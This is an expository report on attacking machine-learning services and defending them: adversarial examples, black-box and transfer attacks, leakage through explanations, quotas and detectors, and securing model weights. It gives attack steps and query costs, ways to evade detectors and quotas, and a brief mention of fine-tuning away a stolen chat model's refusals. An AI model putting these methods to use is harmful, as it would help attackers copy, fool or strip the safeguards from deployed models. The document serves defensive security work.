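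Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why models are so easy to fool. They tested it on a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost purely black and white.

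### Following the gradient in deep networks

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel. For small changes to a particular picture, though, the gradient does the same job, and anyone with the weights can compute it in one backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method changes the picture x to

x + ε × sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce and the attacker increases. One ordinary network misclassified 89.4 per cent of digits altered in this way. A change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, was enough to make a much larger network misclassify a photograph.

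Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing exactly where a network's output bends along a straight line between two pictures. It found many bends even within a small change to a picture, and more in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This is strong evidence against the linear explanation, but the attack still works because the gradient can point the right way even if the slope soon changes.

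Since the slope changes, an attacker does better with several small steps, computing a new gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

x_(t+1) = clip(x_t + α × sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)))

The step size is α, and "clip" moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their version of adversarial training on PGD. They looked for the weights that solve

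min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is any change within the limit. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum trains the model to withstand it. To check whether PGD finds the worst changes, they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would do much better.

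They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allowed the attacker to change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. The network correctly classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered pictures. Its accuracy fell to 56.1 per cent under the one-step attack, 50.0 per cent under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8 per cent under PGD with 20. This was real progress at the time, but the experiments on face recognisers showed that such training can also make inversion easier.

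### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who receives scores but not the weights can estimate the gradient by finite differences, changing one pixel at a time as in model inversion. This takes 10,001 queries for the suitcase classifier, while an attacker who has the weights needs none. A linear model's gradient points in the same direction for every picture, so the attacker can then fool the classifier on any suitcase without further queries.

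With a deep network, the gradient is different for every picture and after every step. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used a more accurate estimate that changes each value both up and down. For Inception-v3, an image classifier whose input has 268,203 values, a single gradient would take 536,406 queries. They avoided most of these queries by changing only a few pixels at a time, starting with the important ones.

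Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, found a cheaper estimate. Their attacker adds a random noise pattern u to the whole picture, then subtracts the same pattern, and compares the two scores. If adding the pattern gives the higher score, it points roughly in the right direction. Averaging over n patterns gives

gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [F(x + σu_i) − F(x − σu_i)] × u_i

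where F is the score of the class the attacker wants and σ sets the strength of the noise. The estimate is rough, but PGD needs only a direction that is right more often than not.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that doesn't estimate a gradient. The attacker covers the picture with faint vertical stripes in random colours, then changes the colour of one randomly placed square at a time. The attacker keeps a change if it narrows the gap between the correct class's score and its nearest rival's, and otherwise undoes it. The squares shrink as the attack goes on. The attack uses squares because image classifiers compute their first layer from small square patches of pixels, and a square of changed pixels covers more of these patches completely than a long rectangle of the same area.

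This attacker only wants the model to give any wrong label. With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, the median number of queries was 24 for Inception-v3, 11 for ResNet-50 and 1 for VGG-16, three well-known classifiers of everyday photographs. A median of 1 means that the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 at least half the time, before the attacker used any scores, so hiding the scores would not have protected the model on those pictures.

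### Working from labels

When the interface returns only a label, Ilyas and colleagues' attacker uses distance from the decision boundary in place of a score, as in label-only membership inference. To estimate that distance, the attacker adds random noise to the picture many times and counts how often the model still gives the label the attacker wants. Each estimate therefore takes many queries.

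*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which works in the opposite direction from the attacks above. It starts with a picture that already gets the wrong label and makes it look more and more like the original. At each step, the attacker tries a small random change that brings the two pictures closer together and keeps it if the label stays wrong. In one example, the attacker started with a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved it toward one of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people saw only the cat, but the model still labeled it "Dalmatian".

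Most of these tries fail, and the Boundary Attack throws the failures away. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use them as well:

1. Start from a picture with the wrong label, for example the original mixed with a lot of noise.
2. Use binary search between this picture and the original to find a point on the decision boundary.
3. Add many small random patterns at that point and record the labels. Average the patterns, adding those that give the wrong label and subtracting those that give the right one.
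4. Move in the direction of this average, which leads away from the boundary, and return to step 2.

Step 3 also estimates a gradient, using yes-or-no answers. On CIFAR-10, after 5,000 to 10,000 queries per picture, the changes to each one were about as small as those found by standard attacks that use the weights.

The table compares these attacks when no pixel may change by more than 0.05. Someone with the weights needs no queries for any of them.

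| Attacker's goal | What the interface returns | Attack | Median queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label (ResNet-50) | Scores | Square Attack | 11 |
| | Label only | HopSkipJumpAttack | between 1,000 and 5,000 |
| | Label only | Boundary Attack | between 5,000 and 20,000 |
| A chosen wrong label (Inception-v3) | All scores | Ilyas and colleagues | 11,550 |
| | Top label and its score | Ilyas and colleagues | 49,624 |
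| | Label only | Ilyas and colleagues | 2.7 million |

The ranges are there because Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured how small the changes were after a fixed number of queries. HopSkipJumpAttack was already close after 1,000 queries, with a median change of 0.057. The comparison is a little unfair to the Boundary Attack because that attack minimises the total change to the picture rather than the largest change to any pixel.

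Removing the scores meant that evasion took roughly 100 times as many queries when any mistake would do, and more than 200 times as many when the attacker wanted a particular one. The effect was larger than in most of the inversion experiments. It partly reflects how good the algorithms were in 2018 and 2019, and a better label-only attack would narrow the gap.

Attacks on commercial services also worked. Brendel and colleagues attacked two services from the company Clarifai that recognise brands and celebrities, using only the names the services returned and ignoring the scores. These models were harder to fool than the public ones, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise. Ilyas and colleagues got Google's Cloud Vision service to return labels of their choice, even though it scored only its top few labels and the scores weren't probabilities.

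### Attacking a surrogate first

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by finding an input that fools a surrogate model and sending it to the target. This works surprisingly often. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) notes that a picture altered to fool one network can fool another with a very different structure, if both learned from similar data. The suitcase example suggests a reason, since a surrogate that gets only 80 per cent of the signs right is a poor copy of the weights but still good enough to change the decision.

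In 2017 Papernot and colleagues trained the surrogate on the target's answers. Their attacker, who needs only labels from the target, starts with a few examples, has the target label them, trains a surrogate, uses it to generate new examples, and has the target label those too. After a few rounds, the attacker computes gradients on the surrogate. Brendel and colleagues wrote that the method works well when all examples of a class look alike, as with handwritten digits, but that nobody had shown it to work on more varied photographs.

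How close does the surrogate have to be? Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with gradients from three sources, using PGD with seven steps each time:

| Source of the gradients | Accuracy of the target under attack |
|---|---|
| The target's own weights | 50.0% |
| A separate network with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
| The same kind of network with ordinary training | 86.0% |
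| No attack | 87.3% |

The ordinary surrogate was almost useless. The surrogate with the same training did over 60 per cent of the damage that the real weights did, although its own weights were entirely different. An attacker who knows how the operator trained a model can therefore get much of the benefit of the weights without stealing them or querying the model to build a copy. An attacker who extracts the weights exactly can do the full damage shown in the first row.

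Attackers can also combine surrogates. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports a test on Google Cloud Vision that used 20 surrogate models and changed pictures by up to 12 brightness steps, or about 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack changed the top label on 91 of 100 pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries per picture. The researchers knew nothing about Google's model and little about its list of labels, and they made only a few hundred queries, far too few to train a good copy. But the test counted any change of the top label as a success, even if the new label was nearly as suitable as the old one. Getting a *chosen* label by transfer is harder, because the surrogate and the target have to make the same mistake. Google may also have changed the service since.

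Attackers use similar methods to look for prompts that get past a language model's safeguards.

### Whether secrecy counts as a defence

The main arguments for keeping weights secret are that attacks through an API are more expensive and easier to notice. In 2018 Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries for one of its classifiers. At that price, the median targeted attack in the table costs about $28 if the API returns all the scores and $6,480 if it returns only labels. At Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests a minute, the first attack would take over six minutes and the second 25 hours. The attacker also has to send thousands of nearly identical pictures, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright point out that a service could treat such a run as fraud. An attacker who has the weights can make the picture without querying the service, so the service has nothing to detect until the finished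 picture arrives.

This is a good argument against attackers who need many queries, but it is much weaker against those who need few. Eleven queries cost less than three cents and are hard to tell from a customer resending a photograph, and an attacker who uses a surrogate may send only two or three. Operators can train a model on adversarial examples made with other networks. Brendel and colleagues report that this was highly successful against transfer attacks in a 2017 competition. But Mądry and colleagues note that PGD reliably fools such models when the attacker has the weights, so this defence depends on keeping them secret.

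Secrecy also misleads the people who test a model. If a defence hides the gradient, the model can look robust, as NegLS did against inversion. Smith and colleagues cite *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, among the work showing that defences had repeatedly passed tests because they hid the gradient.

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, using a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature T. After training, the operator sets T back to 1. The logits going into the exponentials are then T times larger, so the top probability rounds to 1 and the others to 0, and the gradient of the loss vanishes. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100 per cent to 0.5 per cent. When Carlini and Wagner computed the gradient from the logits instead of the probabilities, the success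 rate returned to almost 100 per cent. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, also defeated the defence. On digits, it needed changes barely larger than for an undefended network.

The same thing happened with a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to every pixel. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it against changes limited in total size instead. PGD, run 100 times per picture with full access to the weights, reduced the model's accuracy to 36.0 per cent. Square Attack, which used only the model's scores, reduced it to 2.4 per cent.

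Weights are at least as useful to an attacker as scores, because anyone with the weights can compute the scores and run Square Attack too. The true accuracy against a white-box attacker was therefore at most 2.4 per cent, and the PGD test was too weak to show this. A tester who finds that a black-box attack beats a white-box one should look for a better white-box attack before trusting the model.

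For this reason, robustness figures should assume an attacker who knows the weights and adapts to the defence. If the attack is strong enough, the figure also covers attackers who know less, and it still holds after a leak. But these figures are often poor. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network failed on more than half the pictures under such an attack, and an operator with a model like that still needs the extra protection that secrecy provides.

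Secrecy is also hard to restore once the weights are out. The company has to train a new model, which is harder than changing a stolen password. If it trains the replacement with the same method and similar data, the thief can use the stolen model as a surrogate for it. In the second row of the table on surrogates, which covers this case, retraining raised accuracy under attack from 50.0 to only 64.2 per cent.

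## Designing and guarding the interface

Imagine a service that examines photographs of moles for hospitals. A doctor's program uploads a picture and a patient number. The service returns probabilities for seven diagnoses to eight decimal places, an embedding of the picture, a saliency map (a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the result), the model version, the patient's record and a debug trace. The developers returned whatever they had because that was the quickest way to get the doctor's program working, not because anyone had decided that callers should have all of it.

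### One response, field by field

For each field, a designer can ask who needs it, how precise it has to be, and what an attacker could do with it.

The patient record is the easiest part of the response to remove. The service looked it up because the model uses the patient's age, but the doctor's program already has the record from the hospital's system. Returning it gives a medical history to anyone who can call the service with a patient number. The program needs only a random request number to match an answer to its picture.

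Only the service's engineers need the debug trace, and they can read it in a log on the server. The trace may contain the model's intermediate values, which can reveal more than the embedding.

Hospitals need to know when the model changes so they can trace a run of wrong diagnoses to an update. A release number such as "14" is enough. An attacker can learn from a name such as "resnet50-imagenet-finetuned" which public network to download as a starting point for a surrogate.

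Some hospitals use the embedding to find similar past cases. The service can run that search itself and return only the ID numbers of cases the doctor is allowed to open.

The scores are harder. Suppose that an unnecessary biopsy does 1 unit of harm and a missed melanoma does 19. If p is the probability of melanoma, a biopsy is the better choice when

19 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above 5 per cent. A mole that the model considers 92 per cent likely to be harmless and 8 per cent likely to be a melanoma gets the label "harmless". A doctor who saw only the label would skip a biopsy that the patient should have, so a hard label is too little here.

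The doctor doesn't need eight decimals, and four bands would be enough: below 2 per cent, 2 to 5, 5 to 20, and above 20. A band carries at most 2 bits, while seven probabilities to eight decimals carry up to about 150. The hospital and the operator should agree on the edges in advance, because a caller who can move an edge with each request can find the exact score by repeatedly halving the range.

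*Input threats*, part of the online AI Exchange guide from the security non-profit OWASP, similarly advises operators to hide or blur confidence scores, except in uses such as medical decision support. There, operators should still reduce the detail as far as the task allows. It also warns that attackers can estimate a hidden score by submitting similar inputs and watching for changes in the answer. Reporting scores in bands slows this process but does not prevent it.

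That leaves the saliency map. A doctor may want to check that the model looked at the mole and not at the ruler beside it, and a rough outline on a coarse grid would probably show this. The resulting design has three tiers:

| Field | Booking program | Treating doctor | Vetted auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Biopsy advised, yes or no | One of four melanoma bands | All seven scores, three decimals |
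| Saliency map | None | Outline on a coarse grid | Full map, for test pictures only |
| Similar cases | None | Numbers of cases the doctor may open | None |
| Model version | Release number | Release number | Release number and architecture |
| Embedding, patient record, debug trace | None | None | None |

### Filtering on the server

The table works as an allow-list, so the server sends only the fields listed for a caller's tier. A newly added field stays on the server until someone decides who should get it, whereas with a list of forbidden fields it would go to every caller until someone noticed.

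Having the doctor's program display only the band does not protect the other data if the response itself stays the same. *API 03:2023* describes APIs that return whole objects as the database stores them and leave the client program to filter them for display. An attacker can call such an API directly and read everything the screen would have hidden.

OWASP called this problem "excessive data exposure" in its 2019 list of API risks. In 2023 it merged the entry with the one for mass assignment, in which a server accepts fields that the caller shouldn't be able to set. According to the release notes quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*, both problems stem from a failure to check authorisation for each property of an object.

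*Broken object property level authorization*, a repost of OWASP's advice, gives the example of a user whose video the operator has blocked. The user repeats a legitimate request to edit the video's description but adds a field that sets "blocked" to false, which unblocks the video. In the mole service, a caller might add a field that sets their own tier to "auditor", so the server has to take the tier from the authenticated account and ignore any tier in the request. The repost also recommends choosing each property to return individually and avoiding generic functions such as to_json(), which convert an entire object to text, including fields the developer has forgotten.

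OWASP's *General controls* applies the same principle to data, advising developers to remove fields and records that the application doesn't need. Data that never reached the model or the server can't leak through the interface.

### Why explanations leak

Many saliency maps are gradients of the model's output with respect to the picture, and a gradient can reveal the weights directly. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, start from a linear model, whose gradient is simply its list of weights. For logistic regression, the gradient of the score p is

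∇p = p(1 − p) × w

In the earlier example, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, the score at the input (0, 0) is 0.622, so p(1 − p) is 0.235 and the gradient is (0.470, −0.235). Dividing the gradient by 0.235 gives the weights, and the log-odds of the score give the bias. One query that returns both the score and the gradient therefore replaces three that return only the score. For a model that reads 784-pixel images, it would replace 785.

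Gradients also help an attacker extract a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The network's slope changes where a unit switches on or off, and that change reveals the unit's weights. One gradient query gives the slopes in every input direction at once. With d inputs and h hidden units, Milli and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of h log h queries, while an attacker who sees only the output needs at least d × h.

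They also trained ordinary copies to match both the target's outputs and its gradients. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. On small colour photographs, the same kind of network took 100 queries instead of 10,000. Gradients cut the number of queries only tenfold for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, and hardly helped an attacker who tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18. They helped a lot when attackers had no suitable pictures and used random noise as input, where 10 gradient queries produced a digit classifier with 84 per cent accuracy and 10,000 ordinary queries produced one with 71 per cent.

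Much of the advantage comes from the size of the response, since the gradient for one of these digits contains at least 784 numbers. But a short explanation can also help an attacker. A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision, such as an income 200 euros higher. This gives an attacker a point next to the decision boundary without a binary search. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attack studies, reports that Aïvodji and colleagues used 1,000 counterfactual queries to build a copy that agreed with the target about 93 per cent of the time. Later attackers recovered whole decision trees exactly.

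### What explanations reveal about people

Explanations can also reveal who was in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, look at how unevenly an explanation spreads influence over the inputs. If v_i is the influence of input i and μ is the average influence, they compute

Var(v) = (v_1 − μ)² + (v_2 − μ)² + … + (v_n − μ)²

and guess "member" when the result is below a threshold. Near the decision boundary, a small change to the input has a large effect and the variance is high. As in label-only membership inference, a record close to the boundary is more likely to be an outsider. The attack needs no scores, which means that an operator who returns a label and a gradient map has brought back some of the leakage that hiding the scores removed. It doesn't work everywhere. In tests on artificial data, variance said nothing about membership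 when there were few inputs, became informative with more, and lost some of its value when there were so many that the model failed to learn.

Explanations by example are far worse for privacy. Some systems justify an answer by showing the training records that influenced it most, and when the query is itself a training record, they often return that record. Shokri and colleagues recovered almost the entire training set for data with many inputs by choosing queries that avoided records they had already seen. Unusual records have more influence on training, so members of minorities were at particular risk. The mole service's search for similar cases could have the same problem, so the operator should include only pictures whose patients have agreed to this use.

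A third person can also lose privacy after a perfectly legitimate query. Shapley values, a popular kind of explanation, divide a prediction among the inputs. In a linear model whose inputs are treated as independent, the value for input i is

φ_i = w_i × (x_i − average of x_i)

Suppose a risk score rises by 0.02 for each year of age, the average age is 50, and a patient's report lists age's contribution as +0.4. Then the patient is 0.4 / 0.02 = 20 years older than average, or 70. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that uses this principle against services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker learns the relationship from their own queries, obtains another person's report, and uses it to infer that person's data. The person need not have been in the training set, so differentially private training doesn't protect them. Other researchers have used saliency maps to improve reconstructions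 of the images the maps explain. The mole service should therefore store a saliency map as carefully as the photograph.

Blurring an explanation protects against some attacks better than others. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Shokri and colleagues found that these explanations leak less about membership in the training data, though they attribute this to the method's unnatural inputs, which can also make the explanation less faithful. Milli and colleagues found that SmoothGrad barely protected against copying. In one set of experiments in the review, clipping, masking and noise cut membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent, while in another, disturbing the explanations changed the accuracy of stolen copies by at most 0.65 percentage points. The coarse outline in the table might be safe, but the operator would have to test it separately against copying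 and membership inference. Withholding the map isn't a complete defence either, since an attacker can train a surrogate model and compute explanations from that.

### Accounts and quotas

Smaller responses mostly force an attacker to send more queries, so they work best alongside a query limit. OWASP recommends authenticating callers and limiting how often each one can query the model. To judge a limit, an operator can estimate how long an attack would take by dividing the number of queries it needs by the allowed rate. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about seven days at one query a minute.

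Suppose the mole service allows each clinic 100 pictures a day. The query counts below come from attacks on other models described in earlier sections, so they only indicate the scale.

| Attack | Queries | With one account | With 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, using scores | 11 | minutes | minutes |
| Copying a two-class logistic regression from labels | 827 | 9 days | less than a day |
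| Any wrong label, using labels | 1,000 to 5,000 | 10 to 50 days | up to a day |
| Reconstructing one face from labels | 100,000 | 2.7 years | 20 days |
| A chosen wrong label, using labels | 2.7 million | 74 years | 1.5 years |

A quota protects well against the attacks at the bottom of the table if the service returns only labels, but it is nearly useless against the attack at the top if the service still returns scores. OWASP expects evasion without knowledge of the model to take thousands of queries. That is about right for an attacker who sees only labels, but one who sees scores and will accept any mistake needs far fewer. OWASP also notes that an attacker who prepares the input on a similar model needs no queries.

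The last column shows the usual way around a quota. OWASP suggests identity checks that make new accounts harder to open and a cap on total use across all accounts. The operator of a hospital service can go further than that of a chatbot, since it can sign a contract with each clinic and knows roughly how many moles a clinic sees. Even so, a login identifies the caller but not their intent, and someone may have stolen the password. Quotas can also do harm, so OWASP makes an exception for medical triage, where refusing the 101st patient could be worse than any attack. At that point, the service might alert an employee and keep answering.

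### Spotting suspicious queries

A detector looks for patterns across a caller's queries. PRADA, the best-known one for model extraction, measures the distance from each new query to the closest earlier query from the same caller that received the same label. With ordinary pictures, these distances form roughly a bell curve. Attackers who generate pictures by slightly altering earlier ones distort the curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when the distortion is too large. In its inventors' tests, it caught every extraction attack they tried, with no false alarms.

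Those attackers weren't trying to hide. An attacker can send real photographs, as Jagielski and colleagues did when they copied the classifier trained on Instagram pictures, and the distances then look normal. An attacker who needs artificial pictures can mix them with real ones. Sending nine ordinary pictures for every suspicious one raises the bill tenfold, which may still be cheap. Oksuz and colleagues add that an attacker can spread the queries over many identities, and that attacks with counterfactuals need so few queries that they resemble normal use.

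OWASP recommends looking for groups of very similar inputs over a longer period, even when they aren't consecutive, and for confidence that climbs steadily from query to query. This makes it harder for attackers to hide probes among unrelated requests. But a clinic that tests a new camera by photographing the same mole fifty times produces the same pattern, so a detector is more useful for deciding which users to call than which to cut off.

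### Adding noise to the scores

An operator who has to return scores can distort them. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, do this against membership inference. The attacker in their setting trains a classifier that reads a list of scores and decides whether the record was in the training data. Such a classifier can itself be fooled by small changes to its input, so the defender uses evasion against the attacker:

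1. Train a membership classifier of the defender's own, since the attacker's is unknown.
2. For each response, find a small change to the scores that makes this classifier unsure, with an output near 0.5. The top label must stay the same and the scores must still add up to 1.
3. Apply the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a budget.

If the change in step 2 moves the scores by 0.4 in total and the budget is 0.1, the server can apply it a quarter of the time. The server has to give the same answer whenever a caller repeats a query, or the caller would soon see the true scores. For a given distortion, MemGuard reduced the attacks' accuracy more than the other defences that Jia and colleagues tested, and it needs no retraining.

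*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) criticises the tests for not considering attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it. Its attacks were significantly more accurate on defended models than earlier estimates. MemGuard protects only the scores and doesn't change the labels, so attacks that use only labels still work. Oksuz and colleagues report that attackers who also had explanations could still rank a random member above a random non-member 87 to 89 per cent of the time.

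*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) designs the noise to disrupt copying. A student model learns by following the gradient of its loss, which depends on the scores it receives. The defender alters those scores, within a limit, to turn the gradient as far as possible from its true direction. In the paper's experiments, this raised the copier's error rate by a factor of up to 85. However, if the altered scores still rank the right label first, the copier can discard the scores and train on the labels alone. If they don't, honest customers get wrong answers, which is unacceptable in a service that diagnoses moles.

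Jin and colleagues found that smoothed labels, which did well against inversion, also did not prevent copying through a distillation attack. Smoothing hides how the answer depends on fine details of one image, but a copier wants the general pattern across many images, which the service has to get right to be useful.

### Proving a copy afterwards

An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to prove it, and one way is to use a watermark. The service returns a wrong label for a small, secret share of the pictures it receives, say one in 200. A student model trained on the answers learns some of these errors, and the owner can later test a suspected copy on the same pictures. Suppose there are ten classes and 100 such pictures, and an unrelated model has a one in ten chance of giving each planted label. The chance that it gives 30 or more of them is less than one in a million, so the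 owner can identify a copy that has learned even a third of the errors.

Someone copying the model can weaken this evidence by collecting answers to several similar pictures and discarding those that disagree with the rest, or by training the copy further on other data. The wrong labels also reach real customers, which may be tolerable when the model sorts holiday photographs but not when it checks moles for cancer.

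A fingerprint avoids this by using mistakes the model already makes. The owner searches for pictures that the model misjudges in an unusual way and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. This doesn't affect customers, but the evidence is weaker because independent models trained on similar data often share mistakes, which is also why evasion with surrogates works. The signatures in a language model's logits can't link a distilled student to its teacher, because they depend on the last layer and the student has a different one. None of these methods slows the copying, and they help only an owner who can query the suspect model and take its developer to court.

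### What current guidance asks for

The guides largely agree on limiting the detail in API outputs. In its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, OWASP advises operators to restrict or blur logprobs and logit bias, under the heading "Unbounded Consumption". MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit, includes less detailed outputs and query limits among its mitigations. The AI Exchange is the broadest of the guides and gives the clearest account of the limits of these defences. It says that hiding confidence can resemble gradient masking, which makes a model look robust without making it so, and that operators should test how much protection they get.

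In the 2025 NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues are more sceptical. They warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and detectors, and that differential privacy protects the training data, not the model. The attacks in this report mostly support their view. But a limit is still worth having if it stops the many attackers who have neither the money nor the patience to get around it.

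None of the guides specifies how many decimals to return or how many queries to allow, and they probably can't, because the right numbers depend on the model and the task. An operator therefore has to do something like the exercise with the mole service and then run attacks on the result.

### What honest users lose

The biopsy example shows the most direct drawback of minimal responses. A yes-or-no answer applies one trade-off between errors to everyone, but patients and hospitals weigh those errors differently. The bands are a compromise, and a hospital with a 3 per cent threshold would need different ones.

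People who want to challenge a decision lose more from a minimal response, because a rejected borrower who learns only "no" can't tell whether the bank got their income wrong. A counterfactual, which shows what change would have reversed the decision, would help them correct the mistake or improve their chances, but the same information would help someone copy the model. Milli and colleagues observe that secrecy is a major cause of the demand for explanations, so an operator who closes the interface should expect more people to ask how the model decides. One solution is to explain a decision only to the person it concerns, after checking who they are, and to limit the number of explanations per person, since a borrower needs one or two and the attack above used 1,000.

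Auditors, by contrast, need many answers. To check whether the mole service's probabilities are right, an auditor would collect the cases it scored near 8 per cent and see whether about 8 in 100 were melanomas, then repeat this for patients with darker skin. The auditor couldn't do this if the service returned only labels, and could do it only roughly if it returned wide probability bands. The auditor would also submit thousands of pictures, many of them nearly identical, which would hit the quota and set off the detector.

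*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need access to a model's internals, partly because this lets them run stronger attacks than outsiders can. It discusses technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. For example, an auditor could run tests on the operator's own computers, under contract, and take away only the results. Auditors could answer many questions with less access, such as an account with full scores and a higher quota. The last column in the design for the mole service is for accounts of this kind.

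An independent body would be a better judge of who gets vetted access than the operator, who can turn away critical auditors. Auditors' accounts also need stronger protection than ordinary ones, because an attacker who steals an auditor's password gets the full scores and the higher quota, however little the service returns to everybody else.

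## Keeping the weights from being stolen

Someone who copies the weight files doesn't need an account, so quotas, detectors and trimmed responses can't stop them. They can run the model privately for as long as they like, and the owner can't see their queries or take the model back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

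The thief also needs the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and suitable hardware. A terabyte of weights requires thirteen graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If the thief stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, four processors are enough.

The thief can also change the model. A chat model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and anyone with the weights can train it further on examples in which it complies. This takes far less computation than the original training, because the weights already contain the knowledge. An operator who sells fine-tuning through an API can at least inspect the examples and test the result. A thief also avoids any filters that run outside the model, and can compute exact gradients for inversion and evasion attacks.

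### From storage to deletion

The first protection is to encrypt the stored weights, so that someone who steals the disk can't read them. The operator then has to protect the key. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and uses them internally without releasing them. An HSM is too slow to decrypt a terabyte of weights, so operators usually use two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key that never leaves the HSM encrypts the data key. To load the model, a server sends the encrypted data key to the HSM, which checks that the server has permission, decrypts the data key and returns it.

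This doesn't stop an attacker who controls a server with permission, or an employee who can grant it. Many operators therefore require two people to approve sensitive actions, such as copying the weights or changing the code that handles them. RAND warns that this rule is worthless if one person can override it in software. An attacker who controls two employees' laptops could propose a change and approve it overnight, so RAND's stricter designs add a waiting period of at least 24 hours in which other people can notice the change.

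When a server loads the model, the weights cross the internal network and are then held unencrypted in GPU memory. Encrypted connections protect them on the network. To protect them in memory, the operator can reserve the machines for this model and run only code that its security team has reviewed. While the model serves customers, that code should only accept prompts and return answers.

Backups and old test copies of the weights are easy to forget, and a thief needs to steal only the least protected copy. In 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential material, which RAND cites as an example of carelessly stored data.

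Deleting a model completely is hard because storage systems keep replicas, and deleting a file often leaves its contents on the disk. If every copy is encrypted, the operator can make them all unreadable at once by destroying the key. This fails if anyone kept another copy of the key or saved the weights unencrypted. Losing a key by accident can also destroy a model, a risk that RAND accepts at its highest security level.

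### What researchers may do with the weights

A developer's own researchers need more than text answers because they fine-tune models and study their internal calculations. Much of their software gives them the whole file of weights. RAND describes three ways to let them work without being able to copy it.

One approach lets researchers call only a small set of functions that the security team has checked. The checking is hard because a function can seem harmless and still leak the weights. For example, a function that returns a single weight by its position reveals all the weights to someone who calls it for every position. A researcher who can choose any loss function can define one that equals a single weight, and then read that weight from the reported loss.

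Another way is to let researchers run any code on a protected server but limit how much data can leave it. The last way is to have them work in an isolated room, where they can see everything but can't connect to a network or bring in a storage device.

RAND suggests that developers facing organised criminals or disloyal employees let at most 100 people access the limited server, 50 access the isolated room and 20 make copies. Some of the experts it consulted thought the weights couldn't be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a small group was neither necessary nor feasible.

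### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and collected 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software and bribed employees to a military takeover of the building. The list includes extraction and distillation through the API. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the device it's plugged into. RAND then sorted defences into five levels according to the attackers they should stop:

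| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, a log of who accesses them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few central copies, two-person approval, restricted interfaces, two independent layers of defence |
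| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks or specialised HSMs, armed guards, eight layers |

A security layer counts as independent only if it would still hold if all the others failed. Two firewalls that share an administrator's password count as one layer, because a thief with the password gets through both.

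The levels are expert judgements, and nobody has measured how often a system at SL4 resists a state attack. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also stresses that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. Excellent encryption, for example, doesn't protect a developer against bribery.

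### Work on the highest level

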